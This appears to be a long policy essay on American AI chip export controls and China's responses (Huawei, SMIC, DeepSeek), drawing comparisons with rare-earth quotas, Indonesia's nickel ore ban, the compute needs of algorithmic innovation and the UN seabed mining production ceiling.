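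Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans to connect 8,192. At that size, data between distant chips travels over shared links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on software that assigns related work to nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well the large systems perform.

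The shortage has made Ascend chips expensive. Inc. Russia, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT above 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, because memory was scarce. Epoch AI had assumed $20,000 for the 950DT, and it puts the B300 at roughly $40,000. At the higher price, a Chinese buyer gets about a sixth as much low-precision arithmetic and half as much memory speed per dollar as a B300 buyer. Like a production quota, the controls limit supply and so raise the price Huawei can charge Chinese AI developers.

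### What Chinese AI developers do with the chips

Huawei sells its Ascend AI chips as fast as it can make them. *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, put Huawei's AI chip shipments in the first half of 2026 at 572,000, or 28 per cent of the Chinese market, and Nvidia's at 678,000, or 34 per cent. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in the autumn that Huawei estimated Ascend now outsold Nvidia in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reported that he also conceded each chip was weaker than Nvidia's, and ruled out large exports because Huawei could not meet demand at home.

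DeepSeek's experience shows that Chinese chips are further along in running AI models than in training them. In late November 2026 the company updated its software for running finished models, tuning it for Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the update made the models run considerably faster, but that DeepSeek still trains large models on Nvidia chips. Running a finished model requires reading its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Training depends more on arithmetic speed and on coordinating thousands of chips for weeks. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

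Software accounts for part of that failure. Epoch AI describes the developer software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It may improve, because developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can then correct. Chinese developers also publish more of their methods than American ones do, which gives Huawei more to learn from. Export controls are bringing Huawei more of these developers than any subsidy had.

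Satellite images give an independent check on how much computing power China's chip makers have supplied. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, covers Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. It puts the site's computing power as equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, its power capacity at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reported that this is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in the images to estimate how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the chips could draw. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The size of the site's substation and back-up generators suggested a similar capacity.

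Electricity supply does not explain the difference, because Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Chinese ones. A Chinese site with the same electricity supply as an American one would have only 40 per cent of its computing power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will also have grown by then.

Chinese developers have more computing power than the comparison of two sites suggests, because they also use American chips that they imported legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put their total computing power at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in autumn 2026 and forecast 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chips designed in the United States would provide about 65 per cent of the 2027 total.

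### State money and a protected home market

Beijing began its largest programme of support for chip makers in 2014 and 2015, well before the controls. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the public money spent so far at about $150 billion. The programme's target was for Chinese companies to supply 70 per cent of the chips China used by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* says a third state chip fund, larger than its predecessors, reportedly raised more than $47 billion after the 2022 rules.

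For years the government struggled to persuade Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and machines when they could get better foreign ones. That changed once buyers of foreign equipment had to worry that their next order or spare parts might never arrive. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, and reached about 40 per cent in machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films on them. Chinese buyers had begun to design out American equipment, much as European satellite makers had done with American parts.

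The government now also protects the home market directly. It has reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Reuters, as cited by Heffernan, reports that it has also told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Several companies besides Huawei have benefited. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, and at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 each.

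Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise even as that market shrinks. Suppose Chinese companies used to buy 90 units of computing power from American suppliers and 10 from Chinese ones. If controls cut the American supply to 20 and Chinese makers raise theirs to 20, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 50 per cent while the total falls from 100 to 40. Unlike in this example, China's total computing power has grown. But the market research firm TrendForce's forecast that Chinese chips will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026 is not enough on its own to show how much the industry has gained.

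Spending can also fail to produce useful computing. AI Frontiers cites media reports that as many as 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies ran badly. It suggests that the controls may have made this worse by making AI chips look like a national priority, which encouraged firms with little use for them to buy them, though it calls the evidence weak.

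China's large output of older kinds of chip is even less relevant to AI. Jensen Huang argued in April 2026 that China had enough computing power because it made 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that these include the chips that control washing machines and car engines, and that such chips cannot train a language model. Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, describes the same habit in Washington in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writing that Americans who worry about losing a race to China often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities.

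The controls appear to have reduced investment in AI data centres by China's big internet companies. McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as Chinese ones, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. He attributes the difference mainly to the shortage of chips. The fact that some chips in China sat idle makes this less certain, though the companies with the best uses for AI chips may not have been the ones that owned them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

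### Would China have done it anyway?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that China's chip industry has grown since 2022, but they disagree about what it would look like if the United States had kept selling to China.

CSIS's Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls achieved what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not, because they gave Chinese chip makers committed customers. A toolmaker improves its machine by seeing how it fails in a working factory, which it cannot do while every factory prefers a foreign machine. On this view, any American advantage may be short-lived.

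Some of the CSIS evidence is weaker than it looks. CSIS cites a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022, the first decline in several years, but the rules came out only in October of that year. Its list of recent Chinese achievements also mixes products on sale with a provincial government's five-year targets and a laboratory's reported EUV prototype. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be ready before 2030.

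The opposing argument is that China was already subsidizing its chipmakers, and that they would have advanced further without the controls. In the AI Frontiers account, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and many more afterward, the government would have increased its support, and SMIC would now be second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. Western companies might have built fewer factories because they would have expected SMIC to push prices down. Chinese memory makers would also have had better machines, which would have eased the memory shortage that now limits Huawei.

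Older chips offer a rough test of this argument, since China subsidised them too and the controls mostly did not cover the machines used to make them. According to CSIS, Chinese capacity for older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the global total. In advanced AI chips, where China could not buy the best machines, Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Older chips are easier to make, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference. But with the same government and the same money behind both, China would probably not have done so much worse in advanced chips if it could have bought the machines.

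Chinese research was also becoming more independent long before the chip controls began in 2022. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traced phrases in Chinese patents back to scientific articles, in fields that the US government considers critical. The share of phrases traced to Chinese articles rose from 2 per cent in 2000 to 24 per cent in 2025, while the share traced to American articles fell from 31 to 18 per cent.

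Much of the dispute comes from treating the controls as a single policy. A ban on selling chips gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, but a ban on selling chipmaking machines and memory prevents it from serving all of them. Without the bans, Huawei would probably have fewer orders, and SMIC would have more and better factories. CSIS is probably right that the controls increased the Chinese industry's determination and investment, and AI Frontiers is probably right that they reduced what that investment could produce.

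The argument matters for policy because officials could change one ban without the other. McGuire calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. The sales would help Chinese AI developers immediately but take some customers from Chinese chip makers. He dismissed Beijing's refusal to buy weaker American chips as a negotiating tactic, but the instructions to state-funded data centres suggest that Beijing also wants to keep those customers for Chinese companies.

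### When a stricter rule speeds up a rival

Economists and political scientists have modelled how a control can backfire. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) showed that a sanction on a critical part draws in less productive companies that could not have competed before. The sanction then fails unless almost every supplier, including the new ones, cooperates. A game-theory study, *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (Yoon et al., 2026, cited in Ansari), found that very strict controls can speed up the rival's own development, while very lenient ones let it keep getting around the rules.

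A strict control can push China to build its own chip industry when a loose one would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building the industry would cost China 60. If living with a loose control, by smuggling and using weaker chips, costs it 30, China is better off not building. If living with a strict control costs it 80, building is worthwhile, and the controlling country permanently loses the market. But if the United States and its allies also withhold chipmaking machines, building might cost 120, and China would be better off living with even the strict control.

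China's actual choice was less close, because it had been funding its own chip industry since 2014 and wants independence for military as well as commercial reasons. Stricter chip controls probably could not change that decision, although they did give Chinese chip makers more customers. Suppliers can also cooperate more easily on EUV machines, which only one company makes, than on most goods.

Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuitry, which packs in more transistors without finer printing. Its first phone chip of this kind, on sale since the autumn, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. The controls have a weak point here, because they mostly leave out the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025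 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

Huawei does not expect to stack its Ascend processors until 2030. AI chips are harder to stack than phone chips because they are much larger and hotter, and one bad layer ruins the whole stack. Epoch AI calculated that if half of all two-layer stacks made from phone-sized dies worked, only about 1 per cent of those made from the largest dies would.

Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, which is between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026 but only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

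## How industries respond when an input becomes scarce

Governments have often restricted exports of raw materials, which manufacturers depend on much as AI developers depend on chips. After China limited exports of rare earths in 2010, foreign manufacturers did more research on how to use less of them. After Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore, Chinese companies moved their smelting there. Neither control drove investment out of the industries that used the metals, though Indonesia's manufacturers may have become less efficient.

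### China's rare-earth restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, mostly in tiny amounts, in magnets, batteries, catalysts and lasers. China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 the government cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent. That September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard boats, and China reportedly stopped shipments to Japan. Prices of individual metals rose 10- to 45-fold. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Rare Earth Industry and Export Regime* put the average price of American imports from China at $3,111 a tonne in 2002 and $76,239 in 2011, with most of the rise in the final year. China lifted the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

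In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues examined what happened to the industries that used rare earths. They measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by multiplying the amount of each metal it needed, including the metal in parts it bought, by a score from 0 to 100 for how hard that metal was to replace. They also collected about 30,000 rare earth patents and used GPT-4 to assign each one to an industry and identify inventions that used the metals more efficiently or replaced them.

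Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 per cent more of these metal-saving patents after 2010 than its earlier record and the trend elsewhere would suggest. About a year after prices peaked, a Korean company, Daesung Electric, patented a position sensor that works without rare-earth magnets, citing the cost of the metals. Exposed industries in China, which still had plenty of rare earths, showed no clear increase.

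Exports followed the same pattern. For each standard deviation of exposure, an industry's exports outside China grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3 per cent in total over nine years. The growth came from selling more goods rather than charging higher prices. The effect was strong in Japan, weaker in Europe, and too small to distinguish from zero in the United States.

Electric cars and wind turbines need rare-earth magnets, so a boom in green technology could have produced some of these patents anyway. But the surge in patents faded after China lifted its quotas in 2015, while electric cars kept spreading. Alfaro and colleagues also controlled for each industry's total patenting, its subsidies and the growth of its export markets.

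The comparison shows only that exposed industries did better than others in the same country. The result would be the same whether exposed industries grew by 2.35 per cent a year and the others by 2 per cent, or exposed industries shrank by 1 per cent a year and the others by 1.35 per cent. So the restrictions may have hurt every industry.

### Why research turned to the scarce metals

Suppose a motor maker spends $10 million a year on rare earths and their price rises tenfold. If it can cut its use by only a fifth, it now spends $80 million. An invention that lets it use a tenth less metal was worth $1 million a year before the price rise and is now worth $8 million. But if the company can easily switch to something else and cuts its use by 95 per cent, it spends only $5 million, and the same invention is worth half as much as before the price rise. Research therefore shifts towards saving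 a scarce input when buyers find it hard to replace. Economists call this directed technological change.

This is consistent with the market-size effect, because the market for a metal-saving invention is the amount manufacturers spend on the metal, and that amount grew.

The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1. The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers shift from one input to another when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the relative price of rare earths rises by a factor of p and the elasticity is ε, spending on them relative to labour changes by a factor of

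$$p^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

Alfaro and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.77 for transport equipment and 1.39 for textiles. At these values, if the price of rare earths rose tenfold, relative spending on them before any new inventions would rise by about 70 per cent in transport equipment and fall by about 60 per cent in textiles.

But inventions take time, so in the short run an export restriction should have the effect the government wants. Foreign manufacturers pay more, those that use the most rare earths are hurt the most, and their Chinese competitors gain. To compare the two cases, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade and represented the restrictions as an export tax that makes foreign buyers pay three times the Chinese price.

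| Change in consumption | Technology fixed | Research responds |
|---|---|---|
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |

In the model, research removes about three-quarters of both the foreign losses and China's gain. With research included, the foreign industries that use the most rare earths also gain ground on the others, as they did in the export data. That reversal happens only if inventors respond strongly, and the strength of their response was set to match the patent data, so the model offers an explanation for the patents but isn't independent evidence for them.

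Unlike an export tax, a chip quota would affect every buyer, including those at home. The closest case in the paper is a 20 per cent cut in the world's supply of rare earths without any tax. The price rises and research turns to saving the metals everywhere, foreign industries that depend on them gain no ground on others, and every country loses. China also earns less from its rare earths, so their price must rise by less than the 25 per cent needed to make up for selling a fifth less. The scarcity rent from a quota can therefore shrink, or turn into a loss, once buyers learn to use less.

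### New mines outside China

Few new suppliers entered the market, although high prices should attract them. Rare earth mining expanded somewhat in Australia. The Australian company Lynas began processing rare earths in Malaysia in 2013, but the Malaysian government had approved the plant in 2007, before the price spike. Recycling was uneconomic because most products contain so little of the metals.

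The largest American project, the Mountain Pass mine in California, failed. It had been the world's main source of rare earths until the 1980s, and it closed in 2002. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2012 that production had restarted. Alfaro and colleagues date the reopening to 2015, but the earlier date is probably right because the Congressional Research Service was writing at the time. The mine's owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt and the mine closed again until 2018, when it reopened under a new owner with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder.

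Prices had peaked in 2011, and they fell further as China relaxed its restrictions and manufacturers used less. A mine takes years to open and then needs good prices for many more, so investors were betting on how long China would keep its restrictions. Manufacturers took a smaller risk, because a company that has redesigned a motor to need less of a metal still saves some money when the price falls. This may be why the restrictions led to a lasting stock of patents but very little lasting mining. Chinese chip makers face a risk like that of the mine investors each time Washington considers relaxing its controls, although Beijing has reduced it by reserving some customers for them.

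The problem remained fifteen years later, when China imposed new controls on six rare earths and on magnets in April 2025. The metals trade association MMTA reported in 2026 that companies were speeding up their search for other suppliers but had made only partial progress, especially in magnets and the heavier metals.

### Indonesia's nickel ban

Indonesia has the world's largest nickel industry. Manufacturers use nickel mainly in stainless steel and increasingly in batteries. In 2014 the government banned exports of nickel ore so that companies would process it in the country. Mine output collapsed and export revenue fell, and in 2017 the government allowed some ore exports again. It restored the full ban in January 2020, two years earlier than it had announced.

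Investment in Indonesia's nickel smelters rose sharply. According to *Export Restrictions on Minerals and Metals* (Guberman, Schreiber and Perry, 2024), the country had two nickel smelters before 2014 and at least 29 nickel refineries in 2021, with another 42 plants under construction or planned. It went from producing almost no processed nickel in 2013 to about 40 per cent of the world's supply in less than a decade. Its nickel exports rose from less than $1 billion in 2015 to nearly $20 billion in 2022. In 2022, a tonne of ore sold for about $60, and a tonne of nickel matte, a semi-processed product used to make batteries, sold for nearly $15,000.

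Most of the money came from China. Chinese steelmakers had relied on Indonesian ore and already knew how to process it. The ban was probably the main reason they invested, but Kee and Xie (2025) point out in *Nickel, Steel and Cars* that Beijing was encouraging investment in the region at about the same time under its Maritime Silk Road initiative.

Kee and Xie studied how Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports affected Indonesian companies that use steel, such as makers of cars, pipes and furniture. Once miners could no longer export, they had to sell to a few large smelters, which could push the price down. If miners offer 1 per cent more ore for every 1 per cent rise in the price, a single buyer makes the most profit by paying half of what the last tonne is worth to it. Cheaper nickel made Indonesian steel cheaper, and manufacturers bought more of it instead of importing. Between 2011 and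 2020 the domestic share of their exports' value rose by 5.6 per cent relative to other industries.

Cheap steel also allowed less productive companies to survive. After the ban, more new companies entered the steel-using industries than other industries. These newcomers were smaller than earlier entrants, and average company size fell. Kee and Xie conclude that the steel-using industries became less efficient and that the small companies took resources that more productive companies elsewhere could have used.

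They infer this loss from company size and don't measure productivity directly. Larger companies usually are more productive, but a government trying to start an industry might welcome many small entrants. Another weakness is that the figure for value added comes from a survey of manufacturers for the years up to 2014 and from customs records after that, so Kee and Xie's data source changed at almost the same time as the policy. Comparing steel users with other industries corrects for this only if the change affected all industries equally.

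The government also wanted an electric-car industry. When Kee and Xie visited in April 2025, companies and researchers told them that the country made no nickel-based batteries. Many Chinese carmakers have been moving to iron-based batteries, which need much less nickel, according to The Independent's *Indonesia tightens control on nickel as the US and China scramble*. Scarcity is unlikely to be the main cause of this shift, despite its resemblance to the research that followed the rare-earth restrictions, because it continued while rising Indonesian output was pushing nickel prices down.

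Some investors in Indonesian nickel are now looking elsewhere, mainly because of proposed tax rises and tighter limits on mining rather than the export ban that had brought them to Indonesia. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese investors behind Indonesia's nickel boom scout alternatives as policy changes bite* (2026) that Tsingshan, the world's largest stainless-steel maker, had proposed a multi-billion-dollar industrial park in Madagascar. The mining limits have forced the largest mine to import ore from the Philippines, according to The Business Times' *World's biggest nickel mine in Indonesia told to cut output* (2026).

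An export control can attract investment to the country that imposes it if foreign buyers are allowed to use the input there. Chinese developers don't have that option under American chip controls, because the November 2026 rule also limits how much computing power they can rent, wherever the data centre is. Companies from friendly countries could still move their computing to the United States to avoid waiting for a licence.

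### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like the manufacturers that needed rare earths, AI developers have no good substitute for their input, but they spend far more on it. Of all the industries that Alfaro and colleagues studied, battery makers needed the most rare earths, about $7 worth for every $1,000 of final sales. If the price rose tenfold and they used the same amount, their costs would rise by $62, or about 6 per cent of sales. A Chinese developer who buys Huawei's chips pays about six times as much for the same amount of computation as a buyer of Nvidia's B300. If chips made up half of a developer's costs, paying six times as much for them would multiply its total costs by 3.5.

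The developer therefore has a much stronger reason than a battery maker to save on its scarce input, and much more to make up for. It also needs that input for the research itself. An engineer can develop a magnet-free motor using very little neodymium, but a researcher has to train models to find out whether a new training method works. Scarce chips therefore increase the reward for saving chips but also make the research harder, to a degree that depends on how much compute it takes to develop a good idea.

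### The compute behind past algorithms

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure this. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours limits on AI development. He listed 36 innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

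| Innovation | What it does | Operations used | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Splits the memory needed for training across many chips | Almost none | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the transformer's central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

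Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could still have been developed under a cap. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would have ruled out only about half, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. The hardware cap is extremely strict. Eight H100s running at full speed could repeat all the original transformer experiments in less than an hour and a half, but would need about 40 years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for a single model.

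Limits on operations and limits on the number of chips block different research. ZeRO lets many chips share the work, which the team could test briefly, so the research used very few operations. A limit on operations would have allowed it, but a limit of eight chips would have blocked it. A quarter of the innovations used almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do a mathematically identical calculation and could be checked without training a whole model.

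Barnett concludes that caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably haven't slowed it in rival countries. Chinese companies have the equivalent of millions of H100s, so they can easily find eight for an experiment. This is good evidence against the claim that chip controls would end research on algorithms. It should also concern supporters of caps, because it suggests that dangerous abilities could require less and less compute.

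### Why the estimate may be too optimistic

Barnett counted only published experiments, which leave out many failures. If a team tries 20 ideas for each one that works, it may need 20 times the compute. A method that works on a small model also has to work on a large one, and companies often test that later and elsewhere. He also had to leave out whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. He counted every innovation equally, so the half that a cap would have ruled out could account for more than half of the progress.

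The compute that innovations require is growing quickly too. Among innovations that used significant compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as using better chips. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A team testing 20 such ideas at once would need 20,000, and a cap or an export control could then slow it considerably.

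Some of the growth in compute use may only reflect habit. Researchers with more chips run larger experiments, and in Barnett's data the teams with more hardware used more operations. Under a cap, they would probably try ideas on smaller models and abandon bad ones sooner. Barnett doesn't estimate how much this would help, but he expects scarcity to push researchers towards methods that need less compute to develop and use. The same shift followed the rare-earth restrictions.

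DeepSeek, which wrote software for weakened Nvidia chips, is the best-known example. Barnett counted 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, which probably inflates the count of five. The count also doesn't show what DeepSeek would have invented with more chips. A company that has to choose its experiments carefully may find more ways to save compute but miss ideas that only work at a larger scale.

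### Better algorithms still need chips

Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer paying six times as much for each unit of compute could reach the same ability at the original cost after about 20 months. But its competitors would have advanced by then, because they can use better algorithms too.

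Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips, another has 10,000, and a new method triples what each chip can do. The first now has the equivalent of 300,000 old chips and the second 30,000, so the gap is still tenfold. To close it with algorithms alone, the second developer would need methods ten times as efficient as its rival's, a lead of about two years. It would also have to keep those methods secret, and Chinese developers publish more of their methods than American ones do.

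Better algorithms don't necessarily reduce the demand for chips, either. If a new method halves the number of chips a task needs, and the lower price leads customers to ask for 1.5 times as many tasks, developers need 25% fewer chips. If customers ask for three times as many, developers need 50% more. So far the industry has looked more like the second case. Developers have bought far more chips each year while the compute needed for a given ability kept falling. Other things were also increasing demand, so this doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra orders. But if the pattern held under a chip quota, developers' savings would not wipe out the chip makers' scarcity rent the way manufacturers' savings wiped out China's rare-earth income in the model of a worldwide cut.

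## Production ceilings in seabed mining, oil and memory chips

China and Indonesia restricted exports of raw materials. Governments have also capped production itself, as some campaigners want for AI chips. Texas capped its oil output for four decades, and companies responded by drilling thousands of wells they didn't need. Japan limited its production of memory chips in 1987, and the high prices that followed helped its Korean rivals. In 1982 governments agreed on a ceiling for deep seabed mining, before the industry existed. They dropped the ceiling in 1994, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

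### The seabed ceiling and how it worked

Polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. Companies are most interested in those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Mexico and Hawaii. In the 1970s Kennecott Copper, Lockheed, International Nickel and Sumitomo formed groups to mine the nodules. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, these groups built the equipment and in some tests raised tons of nodules, but none went on to mine commercially.

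At the same time, governments were negotiating what became the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which put minerals outside national waters under a new body, the International Seabed Authority. Countries that mined the same metals on land feared the competition. The UN's *Possible impact of the convention* (1982) reported that copper and cobalt brought in 88 per cent of Zambia's export income and 64 per cent of Zaire's. It projected that seabed mining would have little effect on copper, some effect on nickel, and possibly a serious effect on cobalt and manganese.

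Some of the countries with the most to lose were rich. Canada mined 37 per cent of the world's nickel in 1974, and the Soviet Union, New Caledonia, Australia and Greece together mined another 43 per cent. Writing during the negotiations, Herman used these figures to argue that the dispute over the ceiling was not only between rich and poor countries.

Article 151 of the treaty limited how much nickel the seabed could supply for up to 25 years. United Nations' *Section 3. Development of Resources of the Area* gives the rule, which in symbols is:

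$$C_t = (N_{s-1} - N_{s-6}) + 0.6\,(N_t - N_{s-1})$$

Here *C* is the ceiling in year *t*, *s* is the year commercial mining starts, and *N* is world nickel consumption, smoothed with a trend line through the latest 15 years of data. Seabed miners could supply all the growth in demand from the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that.

If the world uses 700,000 tonnes of nickel six years before mining starts and consumption grows by 4 per cent a year, it reaches about 852,000 tonnes in the last year before mining and 886,000 in the first year of mining. The ceiling for that first year is the 152,000 tonnes of growth before mining plus 60 per cent of the 34,000 tonnes added that year, or about 172,000 tonnes. By the tenth year it is about 397,000 tonnes, nearly a third of world consumption.

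The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run, and capped each mining project at 46,500 tonnes. In the example, the remaining 134,000 tonnes in the first year would have been enough for almost three projects of the maximum size.

The UN's estimate was similar. If mining had begun in 1985, the first ceiling would have been 174,900 tonnes, nearly a quarter of what the world used in 1980. Over 20 years it would have risen to 480,100 tonnes if demand grew 2 per cent a year, or to 1,154,800 tonnes if it grew 5 per cent.

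The ceiling protected the existing sales of mines on land much better than their growth. If demand grew by less than 3 per cent a year, the formula assumed 3 per cent, as long as the resulting ceiling did not exceed the actual growth. Seabed mines could therefore have taken most or all of the growth in a slow market.

The seabed mining ceiling also protected cobalt producers poorly, because the formula counted only nickel. At the metal content and recovery rates the UN cited, producing 174,900 tonnes of nickel would have required about 14 million tonnes of nodules, which would also have yielded some 21,000 tonnes of cobalt. The UN thought cobalt could well be oversupplied.

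### Why the United States objected

In January 1982 President Reagan listed six conditions for accepting the treaty, the first being that it should not deter seabed mining. His negotiator told Congress that the draft had "a protectionist bias which would deter the development of deep seabed mineral resources". Oxman's *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (1994) describes these objections and how governments later answered them.

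The Americans objected to the size of the ceiling and to how the Authority would share it out. A company needed a production authorisation to start commercial mining and normally could not apply for one more than five years ahead, so it might spend years exploring and then find that others had used up the allowance. This was a realistic worry because there was room for about three mines at first and at least four groups of companies were interested.

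Seabed miners could not have counted on a scarcity rent to make up for these limits, because mines on land had no production ceiling and could have expanded whenever the price of nickel rose.

Mining companies disliked other terms of the treaty at least as much. They would have had to share their technology with the Enterprise and with developing countries, and the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's executive council. Fifteen years after mining began, governments would review the rules, and if they could not agree, three-quarters of them could eventually impose changes on the rest. An investor in a mine meant to last decades would have faced a considerable risk of stricter rules later.

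The United States, West Germany and Britain refused to sign the treaty, and most other industrial countries signed but did not ratify it. According to *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002), the mining terms kept industrial countries out of the treaty for more than a decade.

Governments renegotiated those terms between 1990 and 1994. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) states that the paragraphs containing the ceiling "shall not apply". It also ended compulsory technology sharing, released governments from paying for the Enterprise's first mine and, as Oxman explains, gave qualified applicants access in the order they applied. The General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none.

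Governments began applying the new agreement on 16 November 1994, the day the original treaty came into force. The ceiling therefore never limited anyone's output. If it deterred investment, that was only because companies expected it to take effect.

### What happened once the ceiling was gone

The Authority signed its first exploration contracts in 2001. These let the holder survey an area for 15 years but not mine it commercially. International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 contracts in force at the end of January 2026, 19 of them for nodules and the rest for two other kinds of deposit. Only eight of the 31 date from before 2011. Many holders are governments or state institutes rather than private investors. They include the governments of India and South Korea and research institutes in France and Germany.

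| Period | The ceiling | Other conditions | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Under negotiation | Hopes of high metal prices | Companies test mining at sea |
| 1982–94 | In the treaty, but not in force | Low metal prices; major industrial countries stay out | Most companies stop |
| 1994–2010 | Dropped | Low prices until the 2000s | Eight exploration contracts |
| 2011–26 | Dropped | More interest in metals; rules for mining unfinished; growing opposition | 23 more contracts still in force |

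When a contract runs out, the holder must apply to mine or ask for up to five more years. The Authority grants the extension if economic conditions don't justify mining, or if something outside the holder's control has delayed it. Six holders with contracts from 2001 have had two extensions, and all six applied for a third in time for 2026. No company has applied to the Authority for permission to mine. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that commercial seabed mining has not begun anywhere.

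### Why nobody mines the deep seabed

Metal prices explain the lack of seabed mining in the 1980s better than the production ceiling does. A scientific review, *Deep-ocean polymetallic nodules as a resource for critical materials*, attributes the end of most commercial work by the early 1980s to low prices. The UN's 1982 study also noted doubts about an initial rush to mine the seabed, because seabed nickel would probably cost more than nickel from some mines on land.

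However, low prices and the prospect of the ceiling came at the same time, so timing alone can't separate their effects. UN staff were already calculating ceilings in early 1981, and the companies knew a ceiling was coming.

American law provides a partial test of whether the ceiling deterred mining. In 1980 Congress passed an act that let American companies explore and mine the international seabed without the treaty or its ceiling. The US government issued four exploration licences in 1984. The holders gave up two of them in the 1990s, and Lockheed Martin still has the other two. Although these companies had a way around the ceiling, none of the licences has led to a mine. The test is only partial because banks might have refused to lend against claims that most other governments did not recognise.

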